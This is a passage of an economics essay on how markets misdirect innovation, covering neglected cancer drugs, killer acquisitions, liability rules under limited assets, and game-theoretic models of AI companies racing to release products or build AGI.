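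A fund that needs one huge success also has less reason to back products for poor buyers. A treatment for 10 million people who can each pay $5 a year has a market of $50 million a year, while one for 100,000 people who can each pay $10,000 a year has a market of $1 billion. The first might do far more good, but only the second could give the fund the return it needs.

Real funds show much the same pattern. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), a review of American data by Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, found that fewer than one in 200 new firms get venture money, yet these firms make up nearly half of the start-ups that later list on the stock market. The model clearly works for companies that suit it, but the review found that they come from a very narrow band of technologies. Software and online services suit it well because a start-up can learn cheaply and quickly whether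 customers want its product. Clean energy and new materials usually take much longer and cost much more to test.

Investment capital is also concentrated. About 50 investment firms, roughly 5 percent of those raising funds, raised half of the capital between 2014 and 2018. This is hard to reconcile with More's picture of a market that draws on knowledge scattered among millions of people, because a small group of investors decides which products reach customers, even though customers still decide which of those survive.

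Lerner and Nanda's evidence can't show that the projects investors turned down would have worked. Clean energy start-ups may have received less money because their ideas were worse. To show that the market is missing something valuable, researchers need a field where they can estimate what firms would have developed if results had come sooner.

### The missing cancer drugs

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found such a field in cancer medicine. Companies usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes longest when the patients are least ill. The paper compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011. A private company paid for the trial for advanced cancer, which took 3 years, while the National Cancer Institute, a public agency, paid for the 18-year trial for early cancer.

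Patents make the wait more costly for a company. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and firms usually file when they discover a drug, well before they can sell it. After an 18-year trial, a company would have at most two years to sell the drug without competition. Managers who care too much about quick results would avoid such a project even if the patent lasted longer.

Budish and colleagues counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10 percent of whom survive five years. About 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70 percent of whom survive five years, and 523 were for prevention.

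This could instead be because early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, or because dying patients want new drugs more. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that a drug works, in place of proof that patients live longer. In leukaemia, for example, a trial can use blood cell counts, so a drug for patients with good prospects needn't take longer to test. Among these cancers, longer survival was not linked to less research.

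Patients seem to have benefited. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for both the more and the less deadly leukaemias and lymphomas. Among other cancers, it improved mainly for the deadliest.

Budish and colleagues also found that private and public funders both paid for fewer trials where results took longer, which makes sense because everyone prefers a quick cure to a slow one. But the drop was significantly steeper for private funders. All six drugs that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

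They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer waits, worth $89 billion if each year is valued at $100,000. The figure is rough because they used cancers with surrogate endpoints to estimate what would have happened in the others. They also can't say how much of the problem comes from patents and how much from impatient managers. The evidence that private firms neglect slow projects is much stronger than the evidence for the exact number.

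Some later work seems to disagree. In 2018, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reported that companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Survival is often good in all of these except lung cancer, and much worse in stomach and liver cancer, which got less attention. But this compares different organs, and breast and prostate cancer are common in rich countries, so market size could explain the result. The same paper found that funders had little interest in running cancer trials in African countries, as expected where buyers are poor. In 2022, *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that industry funded 75 percent of trials in those cancers, and that two-thirds of the trials were for palliative treatment, given to patients whom doctors don't expect to cure.

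Wider use of surrogate endpoints would speed up research on early cancers, but a surrogate can mislead. American regulators approved the drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth, then withdrew the approval in 2011 after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that researchers must first run many trials to learn whether a surrogate is reliable, which uses up some of the time the surrogate was meant to save. Companies may not wait for those trials, since according to *Cancer medicines* they favour the endpoints that get a drug to market fastest, whether or not those endpoints are valid.

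### Buying a rival's project to end it

Even if a project gets funding, another company may buy it and then drop it. The company in the earlier example makes $60 million a year from the only drug for a condition. A start-up is developing a slightly better one, and if that drug reached the market, each firm would make $20 million a year. The new drug is therefore worth $20 million a year to the start-up, but keeping it off the market is worth $40 million a year to the established company, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. Once the company owns the new drug, launching it would raise its profits by only $10 million a year, to $70 million. If the remaining trials cost more than that increase is worth, the company will drop the project.

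Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tested this in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), using data on more than 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects that targeted the same disease in the same way as a drug the buyer already had were about 23 percent less likely to continue than other acquired projects. The effect was stronger when the buyer had more to protect, because it faced little competition or the patent on its own drug had many years left.

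These deals clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the American competition authorities. Some buyers might drop a project because they have found that it doesn't work, but that would not explain the clustering. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions they studied were intended to end a rival's project.

Investors might back fewer start-ups if such sales were banned altogether. Griffith and Van Reenen note that venture capitalists now often plan to sell a start-up to a technology giant, whereas in the 1990s they would have hoped to list it on the stock market. Buyers also often keep what they buy. Facebook built Instagram into a much larger product, although we don't know what it would have become as a competitor.

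### Paying for what the market leaves out

The economist Daron Acemoglu treats cases like these as examples of a general problem. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), he argues that firms choose what to invent according to what they can charge for it, and that their choices can differ systematically from what would benefit society most. A drug company can earn more from treating a disease than from preventing it, and an energy company doesn't pay for all the damage from its fuel. Drawing on earlier studies, he estimates that these distortions could be large in health care, energy and industrial automation. He calls the evidence suggestive because it relies on rough estimates of the harms and benefits that prices leave out.

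Defenders of the Silicon Valley model reasonably reply that venture capital doesn't have to fund everything. Governments can pay for research that is too slow or too unprofitable for private investors, and firms can turn the results into products and spread them. Arrow reached a similar conclusion about research, particularly basic research, which mainly helps other researchers. Google, which began as university research, fits this division of labour.

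Public funding has also filled some of the gap in cancer research. SWOG's *14+ Million Years of Life* (2022), from a publicly funded cancer research network, credits 162 American trials since 1980 with 14.2 million additional years of life. The figure shows that public funders' successes can be very large, but not how often the funders choose well, because it covers only trials with positive results.

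Andreessen would object that officials don't know enough to direct research. A prize partly avoids this problem because the government only has to choose the goal, and companies that fail to reach it get nothing. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers would receive for supplying poor countries with pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But suitable vaccines were already close to completion when the scheme began, so it is better evidence that a prize can get a product made and delivered than that it can produce a new invention.

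Goldstein and Salib would support a state-run AI laboratory with a specific goal that companies were unlikely to pursue. They doubt that a government could win a general AI race against private developers, given that Meta was reportedly offering individual engineers $100 million. Much of the public money might also replace private investment that would have happened anyway, though this is less likely for work that no company wants to do.

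## When does a firm gain by selling something that harms others?

Companies that neglect useful products can also sell ones that do more harm than good. They may have reason to do so even without rivals, though people often blame competition. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) therefore starts with a single AI developer. It later adds a second firm, which can lead both firms to release too soon.

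A firm has developed a new product, and nobody yet knows whether it is safe. If it is, the firm earns a profit and its customers get some consumer surplus. If it isn't, the product causes a disaster, and the firm has to pay for part of the damage.

Suppose the product would be worth $100 million to society if safe and would do $1 billion of damage if unsafe. The firm would keep $2.2 million of the $100 million. This 2.2% share is Nordhaus's average for the American economy, used here only as an illustration.

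### How much of the harm should a firm pay for?

Releasing the product is good for society if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm. If *p* is the chance that the product is unsafe, this means (in millions of dollars):

(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 1,000

This is true when *p* is below 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9.1 percent. The firm does the same sum with its own profit and its own liability. If it would have to pay $22 million after a disaster, it will release the product when:

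(1 − *p*) × 2.2 > *p* × 22

The limit is again 9.1 percent, because the firm keeps 2.2 percent of the benefit and pays for 2.2 percent of the harm. According to Choi and colleagues, the firm's interests match society's when the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by its liability, equals consumer surplus divided by profit. Here the first ratio is 978 ÷ 22 and the second is 97.8 ÷ 2.2, and both are about 44.5.

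With any other liability, the firm's limit is wrong:

| Whose gains and losses count | Gain if safe | Loss if unsafe | Release pays if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 million | $1 billion | 9.1% |
| Firm liable for $22 million | $2.2 million | $22 million | 9.1% |
| Firm liable for $5 million | $2.2 million | $5 million | 30.6% |
| Firm liable for all the harm | $2.2 million | $1 billion | 0.22% |

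If the chance of harm is 20 percent, the firm liable for $5 million expects to make $760,000 by releasing the product, while society expects to lose $120 million. Pessimists have this failure in mind. But a firm can also be too cautious. If the chance of harm is 1 percent, the firm liable for all the harm expects to lose $7.8 million and keeps the product off the market, although society would expect to gain $89 million from its release.

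More's principle that whoever causes damage should pay for it would therefore block many worthwhile products if firms really kept only 2 percent of the benefit. A firm that keeps more of the benefit should pay more. A drug company whose patent let it keep $40 million of the $100 million benefit would need to be liable for $400 million.

More could reply that victims have a right to full compensation, whatever it does to incentives, and $22 million would give them about two cents for each dollar they lost. A government could also match the firm's share of the harm to its share of the benefit by making it pay for all the harm and rewarding it for all the benefit. But officials would then have to measure the benefit, and the reward would cost taxpayers a great deal.

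The $22 million leads the firm to make the right decision about release, but it gives the firm far too little reason to make the product safer. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would cut the chance of harm from 5 percent to 4 percent. Society would gain $11 million on average, but the firm would gain only $242,000, so it won't pay for the measure. The measure would be worth the money to a firm liable for all the harm, but that firm wouldn't sell such a risky product in the first place. Choi and colleagues leave spending on safety out of their model and suggest it as a subject for further research.

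### Releasing now or testing first

Suppose the firm can choose when to release its product. It has two years in which to sell it, and each year on sale would bring the benefits above. It can release the product immediately, or spend the first year on a test that would catch 80 percent of unsafe products and never flag a safe one. An unsafe product causes its disaster in its first year on sale, and the firm then withdraws it.

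If the chance of harm is 10 percent, immediate release is worth $80 million to society on average, and testing first is worth $70 million, because society loses a year of benefits during the test. That result supports Bailey's view that people should learn by trial and error. If the chance of harm is 20 percent, immediate release loses $40 million on average, while testing first gains $40 million. A firm liable for $22 million would run the test, but a firm liable for $5 million would skip it, because it expects to make $2.5 million by releasing at once and only $1.6 million by waiting.

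The case for early release depends on the firm being able to withdraw the product. Choi and colleagues note that otherwise the firm gains nothing from what it learns. If an unsafe product did the same damage again in the second year, immediate release at a 10 percent chance of harm would cost society $20 million on average, instead of gaining it $80 million.

### Counting both sides of enhancement

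Writers on human enhancement have often focused mostly on one side of this comparison. Bailey stressed the benefits to people who never buy an enhancement, while Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, stressed the harms.

Birch was answering the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who had argued that much opposition to enhancement comes from an irrational preference for things as they are. They proposed that anyone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower people's intelligence should explain why today's level happens to be the best one. Birch objects that their case relies on individual choice, and therefore on markets, in which buyers and sellers can both gain by passing costs to other people. In his example, an enhanced child gets better grades and a better job, and the company selling the enhancement makes a profit, but other people pay higher taxes or lose public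 services to fund the extra education that enhanced children need.

Birch is right that we can't judge a sale's effect on everyone else from the fact that buyer and seller agreed to it, and this is a good reason to calculate that effect. But his example is weak, because he gives no figures and clever children might be cheaper to teach. He also accepts that enhanced adults could add to human knowledge. If that benefit were large and the company earned little from it, the company might sell too few enhancements, even with taxpayers bearing some of the cost.

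### Why firms may pay too little

In practice, a firm's liability depends on what it owns and on what victims can prove, neither of which has much to do with its share of the benefit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyses the effect of limited assets. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000. In another of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can't lose more than it has. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

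This is a serious problem for the Silicon Valley model because young companies own so little. A start-up with $5 million in the bank is like the firm liable for $5 million, whatever a court says it owes. Its investors can't lose more than they put in. The start-up also has no reason to become more careful as the possible harm grows. If its product could do $100 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, society would want it released only if the chance of harm was below 0.1 percent, but the start-up's limit would still be 30.6 percent.

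Large firms have more to lose, but Shavell points out that a drug with bad side effects could cost even a large company everything it owns.

A firm's incentive to prevent harm also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose a company with $100 million has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and could halve that chance for $800,000 a year. This precaution would reduce the harm to society by an average of $5 million a year. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $500,000 a year, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million, so the company wouldn't take it. Under negligence, the company would take the precaution, because doing so would free it from liability altogether, which is worth $1 million a year.

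Shavell concludes that limited assets reduce a firm's care less under a negligence rule than under strict liability. But under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity. A court also has to know what proper care would have been, which is hard to judge for a technology that nobody has used before.

Insurance could cover what the firm can't pay, but a firm with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that somebody else would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are. If they can't, a fully insured firm may take less care, because it no longer risks even its own assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*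 (Shavell, 2005) adds that such requirements may keep out some firms that have few assets but ought to be in business.

A firm also avoids paying if nobody sues. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell calculates what a firm expects to pay by multiplying the chance of a lawsuit by the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. A company with $50 million in assets that does $1 billion of harm and has a one in ten chance of being sued successfully therefore expects to pay $5 million. Shavell thought this was a particular problem for health and environmental risks, where the harm may affect many people slightly or be hard to trace. If a product costs ten million people $20 each, the harm totals $200 million, but few of them will hire a lawyer to recover $20.

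Delay makes the expected bill even smaller. An investor who wants a return of 20 percent a year would value a $100 payment due in thirty years at about 42 cents today. A government that discounted future payments at 3 percent a year would value it at about $41.

Even when everyone agrees on the statistics, victims may be unable to prove who harmed them. Suppose 100 people in a town would normally get a certain cancer, and pollution from a factory raises the number to 130. Each patient can show only a 23 percent chance that the factory caused their cancer. A court that requires more than 50 percent would award nothing, although the factory caused 30 cancers. If the number rose to 210 instead, each patient could show a 52 percent chance, and the factory might have to pay for all 210 cases even though it caused only 110.

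In his 1983 model, Shavell found that it is often best to use regulation alongside liability rather than in place of it. Firms in the model know more about their own risks than officials do, and a uniform safety standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous ones. But liability adds nothing to regulation if firms have few enough assets or a small enough chance of being sued.

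### Could people bargain over the harm instead?

Someone who trusts markets could object that this gives courts and officials too large a role. If an activity harms people by more than it is worth to the firm, the people harmed could pay the firm to stop.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes this argument using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he will keep the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it means turning down that money. Under either rule, he keeps a steer worth $4 and gives up one worth $2, so the rule affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

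Coase also objected to treating one side as the culprit, because the victim can sometimes avoid the harm more cheaply. Suppose the farmer makes $2 from a field where the cattle do $3 of damage, and the rancher must pay for that damage. Both are better off if the rancher pays the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted.

The result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. He accepted that regulation might work better for harms that affect a great many people, such as factory smoke. But he thought economists tended to overrate regulation, since officials make mistakes and face political pressure, and he pointed out that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

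His argument works well for an AI developer and a business customer, who can agree in a contract who pays if the system fails. It works badly if the system could harm millions of strangers, because each of them would prefer to let the others pay for safety, many wouldn't know they were at risk, and those not yet born couldn't bargain.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard disagreed with Coase and preferred to rely on property rights. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he imagines a railway whose smoke does $100,000 of damage to an orchard. The farmer loves the orchard and wouldn't accept less than $1 million to put up with the smoke. But if the law lets the railway pollute, the farmer probably can't raise that much to make it stop. The legal rule therefore affects how much smoke there is, and it matters most when people could lose something they can't replace.

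Rothbard would give the right to the farmer. Anyone who physically invades another person's body or property would be liable, however reasonably they had behaved, and a court could order them to stop. But Rothbard's conditions remove much of the extra protection from polluters that this rule seems to offer over a negligence rule. As the economist Bryan Caplan notes in his *Bet On It Book Club*, the victim must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that this particular defendant caused the harm. If a million people pollute at once, no victim can prove that, so they can all keep polluting.

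Rothbard also wanted only the people who committed a wrong to be liable for it. A victim might then have to collect from an employee instead of the employer, who usually has more money. Shavell, by contrast, suggested extending liability to employers and shareholders. Rothbard also counted only physical invasion as a wrong, so under his rules a company would owe nothing if its chatbot spread a false accusation that ruined someone's career.

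His approach is least suited to irreversible disasters. He quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who held that an act "must be more than 'risky'" before others may use force to prevent it. By that standard, a court could hardly stop a company from releasing a product with a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the victims could sue only after they were harmed.

Waiting until harm occurs and then suing is acceptable when a stray cow has eaten some crops, because the rancher can pay for them. It is much less acceptable when the harm kills people, whom no payment can bring back, or costs more than the company and its insurers own. In those cases a lawsuit can at most bankrupt the company, and a start-up already runs that risk if its product doesn't sell.

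## Why might competing firms move faster than any of them wants?

Even without competitors, a firm may release a dangerous product because it pays for too little of the harm. Competition can also lead two firms to release too early, even though both would make more money if they both waited.

Suppose two companies have each built a new AI product. Each can release it now or spend a year testing it first. The table shows what they can expect to make, in millions of dollars:

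| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | A makes 40, B makes 40 | A makes 24, B makes 46 |
| A releases now | A makes 46, B makes 24 | A makes 35, B makes 35 |

If B tests, A makes $46 million by releasing now and $40 million by testing. If B releases now, A makes $35 million by releasing now and $24 million by testing. A should therefore release now whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both release, and each makes $35 million instead of the $40 million it would have made if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

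Now suppose a head start is worth less, so that a company releasing alone makes $38 million and its slower rival makes $32 million. A still wants to release if B does. But if A expects B to test, it prefers to test too, because it makes $40 million if both test and $38 million if it releases alone. Both releasing and both testing are now equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

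The difference matters for policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each company would break a promise to test, so only an enforceable rule can help. In the other game, a promise that both companies believe is enough.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals would stop as well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. The exchange fits both games, since in each, both companies prefer a joint delay to a joint rush. We can't tell from it whether either company would keep to a pause once its rivals had stopped.

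*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first weakens their reasons to be careful. The danger also grows as developers learn more about one another's capabilities. But each developer chooses only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down. Later models allow such responses, and some have more hopeful results.

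### How much is a head start worth?

The numbers in the table come from a simple case of the two-firm model in Choi and colleagues. In this case, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and a year of testing would reveal which. If they are safe, the whole market brings in $100 million of profit a year for two years. There is a 20 percent chance that they are unsafe, in which case a lone seller would have to pay $450 million. Two sellers would split both the profit and that payment.

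- If both companies test, they have an 80 percent chance of sharing one year's profit, which is worth $40 million to each.
- If both release now, each has an 80 percent chance of making $100 million over two years and a 20 percent chance of paying $225 million. That comes to $35 million.
- If one releases alone and the product is safe, it makes $100 million in the first year. It then keeps 70 percent of the market when its rival arrives, for another $70 million. After allowing for the chance of a disaster, it expects $46 million, and the rival expects $24 million.

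The 70 percent is the first-mover advantage, and the outcome depends heavily on it:

| Share the first company keeps | It makes, releasing alone | Its rival makes, testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $46 million | $24 million | Both release now |
| 60% | $38 million | $32 million | Both release now, or both test |
| 55% | $34 million | $36 million | Both test |

Choi and colleagues attribute an early release in the middle row to "fear of missing out", because each company releases early only if it expects the other to.

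Nobody has measured this share for AI developers. A company that releases early collects data from its users, who may find it a nuisance to switch later. It can also use its models to help build the next ones. But Choi and colleagues cite work suggesting that the data advantage is weak where a model soon stops learning much from additional users. If followers catch up within about six months, as Goldstein and Salib describe, the first company may not keep much more than half the market for long.

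Similar products make the race worse. Suppose the first company keeps 65 percent. If both products share the same faults, each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. If their risks are independent, both testing is also an equilibrium, because a head start is worth having only if the rival eventually enters the market, and a rival with an independent product may find it unsafe and stay out. Many AI products are built on a small number of underlying models, so shared faults are a realistic assumption.

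Setting liability correctly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a liability of $450 million would make a single firm's choice match society's. The two companies would then agree with society that testing is best, but at a 70 percent share both would still release now. Liability above $560 million would make both test, but it would also make a company without rivals too cautious.

### When everyone waits for someone else

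Competition can also delay a release. Suppose the test catches only 80 percent of unsafe products, the liability is $600 million, and the first company keeps 55 percent of the market. If one company releases, the other can learn from the result whether its own product is safe before releasing it. The company that goes first can expect to make $4 million, while the one that waits can expect to make $36 million.

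If both firms test, each makes $18.4 million, for a total of about $37 million. Together they would make $40 million if at least one released now, but neither wants to go first, so both test.

This outcome is bad for the companies but may be better for the public. Choi and colleagues show that if a disaster would be harmful enough to society, and the two years count about equally, society does best when neither company releases in the first year. In that case, companies that wait to learn from a rival's mistakes also protect the public.

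### Do more firms mean more risk?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026) study a race among any number of firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

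They find that when more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be unsafe. Part of the intuition is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, which happens half the time with two equal firms and one time in ten with ten.

There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though whoever builds AGI can expect to lose money. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion. With few firms, the chance of catastrophe might be 20 percent, so the winner would gain $40 billion on average. More firms might raise that chance to 40 percent, and the winner would then lose $20 billion on average.

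A firm in the second situation would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if four others are going to build it, the firm's expected loss is still $80 billion if it stays out. If it joins, has a one in five chance of winning, and hardly changes the risk by entering, its expected loss falls to $68 billion. Dziuda writes in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, although they might just believe that their own company would be more careful than the others.

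Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources make a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend enough of them on safety. Above that number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computer chips could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in an industry with few firms.

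These results challenge Goldstein and Salib's decision to treat catastrophic risk and market power as separate subjects. If the number of competitors affects the risk, a government choosing a competition policy for AI has to consider that risk as well as prices and innovation. But it doesn't follow that a monopoly would be safe.

### When would profit-seeking firms slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two firms might slow down without any government rule. Each firm can change its speed at any time, anywhere from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate below full speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, there is a hazard, which is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already. A disaster permanently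 ends both firms' profits.

Pacing means slowing down so that safety can keep up. To see when it pays, suppose that:

- safety research advances at half of full speed;
- a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 10 percent a year;
- its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 6 percent a year;
- the hazard is the same however far the leader has gone beyond safety.

If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 4 percent a year, but both face the hazard. If both go at half speed, profits grow by 2 percent a year without it. Slowing down together lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points, so both do better at half speed if the hazard is above 2 percent a year.

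For instance, if each firm makes $100 million a year and discounts future profits at 10 percent, pacing is worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), or $1.25 billion, to each. Racing with a hazard of 3 percent is worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.04 + 0.03), or about $1.11 billion.

The firms may still race, because a firm that slows down alone loses profits without making anyone safer. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other moves ahead, and the danger continues because it depends on whichever firm is leading.

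A firm that is ahead can remove the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. But at half speed it loses 5 of the 10 percentage points of growth that come from its own progress, and it doesn't get back the 3 points it would gain if its rival slowed down too. So it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above 5 percent a year.

| Hazard per year | Do both gain by slowing down together? | Does a leader gain by slowing down alone? | Possible outcomes |
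|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | No | No | Racing |
| 2% to 5% | Yes | No | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Yes | Yes | Pacing |

In the middle range, the firms are in the second of the two games at the start of this section. One way to keep both firms pacing, at half speed, is the threat that if either races, both will race forever. The threat is believable because racing is each firm's best response to a rival that races.

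Low hazards may be the most worrying for the public. Both firms prefer to race when the hazard is 1 percent a year, which gives a 26 percent chance of disaster over thirty years. They accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Faster profit growth would make them accept more risk. If racing together raised profits by 20 percent a year instead of 4, pacing would be worth it to them only at a hazard above 10 percent a year.

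Faster safety research helps because firms then have to slow down less. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the limits of 2 and 5 percent would fall to 1 and 2.5 percent. Patience also helps if the hazard grows as firms get further beyond safety, since impatient firms give little weight to dangers years ahead. This is a reason to worry about companies whose backers want their money within ten years.

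Firms can also reach a point where stopping is no longer worthwhile for them. Suppose the hazard is 3 percent and both firms have already gone beyond what is safe. They could stop and let safety research catch up, but they would forgo growth and still be in danger while they waited. With the numbers above, waiting more than about 2.6 years would be worth less to them than racing on.

### What secrecy does

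A company may have a much more capable AI model in its laboratory than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their analysis as a fixed delay between building a technology and releasing it. A firm can then develop technology at full speed in secret while its rival keeps to half speed. If the delay is two years, the firm can gain a lead equal to one year of full-speed progress before the rival finds out.

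Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. At 3 percent a year, with the other numbers unchanged, firms can keep pacing if the delay in detecting a rival's racing is no more than 4.8 years. At 2.2 percent, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about ten months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, track their internal progress. This would help each company as well as the public, because rivals that can check its progress have less reason to race.

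The model assumes that technology becomes dangerous only when a firm releases it. If accidents can also happen inside a laboratory, secrecy is more dangerous than the model implies.

### What distrust does

*Racing to Ruin* deals with a different kind of secrecy. A firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. At some point the danger of going on outweighs the gain for a firm whose rival has stopped. If each firm can see what the other is doing, neither goes past that point. Either can safely stop first because the other will see it and stop too.

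Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If we read their unit of time as a year, racing in their main numerical example is expected to cause a disaster after about a year. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than fifteen years, on average, to find out that its rival has stopped. Few secrets last that long, so the delay alone is a minor obstacle to stopping in this example.

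Distrust is more serious. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops racing. If a firm thinks there is less than about a 5 percent chance that its rival is reasonable, both race in every equilibrium, even with instant news. This threshold is low only because racing is so deadly in this example. If the hazard were 60 percent a year instead of 100, the threshold would be 13 percent.

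More openness can also make things worse. Take two firms that each see an 8 percent chance that the other is reasonable:

- If news takes three years, they may manage to stop on an agreed date. Either could instead keep going until it was sure the other had stopped, but three more years of danger is a high price for being sure.
- If news takes one year, waiting to be sure is cheap enough to be tempting. Each firm would rather wait, so neither stops and they race until disaster.
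- If news takes three months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow. Racing forever is still possible, but the chance that two reasonable firms do so is at most about 60 percent.

This seems to conflict with the case for outside evaluators because the two models make different assumptions about how a firm can respond to cheating. An evaluator who reveals secret progress helps a firm respond by speeding up again. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped can never restart, so it cannot punish a rival that continues. Most real pauses can be reversed, so the case for evaluators is more relevant. But a partial improvement in monitoring may achieve little if companies deeply distrust each other.

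### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much a race might speed up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period sooner improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory wipes them all out.

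| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

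The common rule is the single research share that would be best for the laboratories as a group. Under it, they would choose to take almost four times as long as they do when competing.

However, the figures depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for an 18-month race to happen, and how much the laboratories would then gain by agreeing to slow down, but it doesn't predict that the race will happen.

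Competing firms would move faster than any of them wants only if arriving first mattered a good deal. A laboratory deciding whether to delay another month weighs the danger it would avoid against what it would lose. Under the common rule, the delay is worth accepting if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 points, on a scale where a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is about 139 points. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Counting only a third of the hazard its own speed adds raises its requirement to 0.75 points, and competition for the prize accounts for the rest. In the fitted model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

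With a lower risk, the gap is smaller but still large. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8 percent. If the chance were below about 12 percent, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability even without a prize, because the danger would be too small to deter them. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not for a race at full speed.

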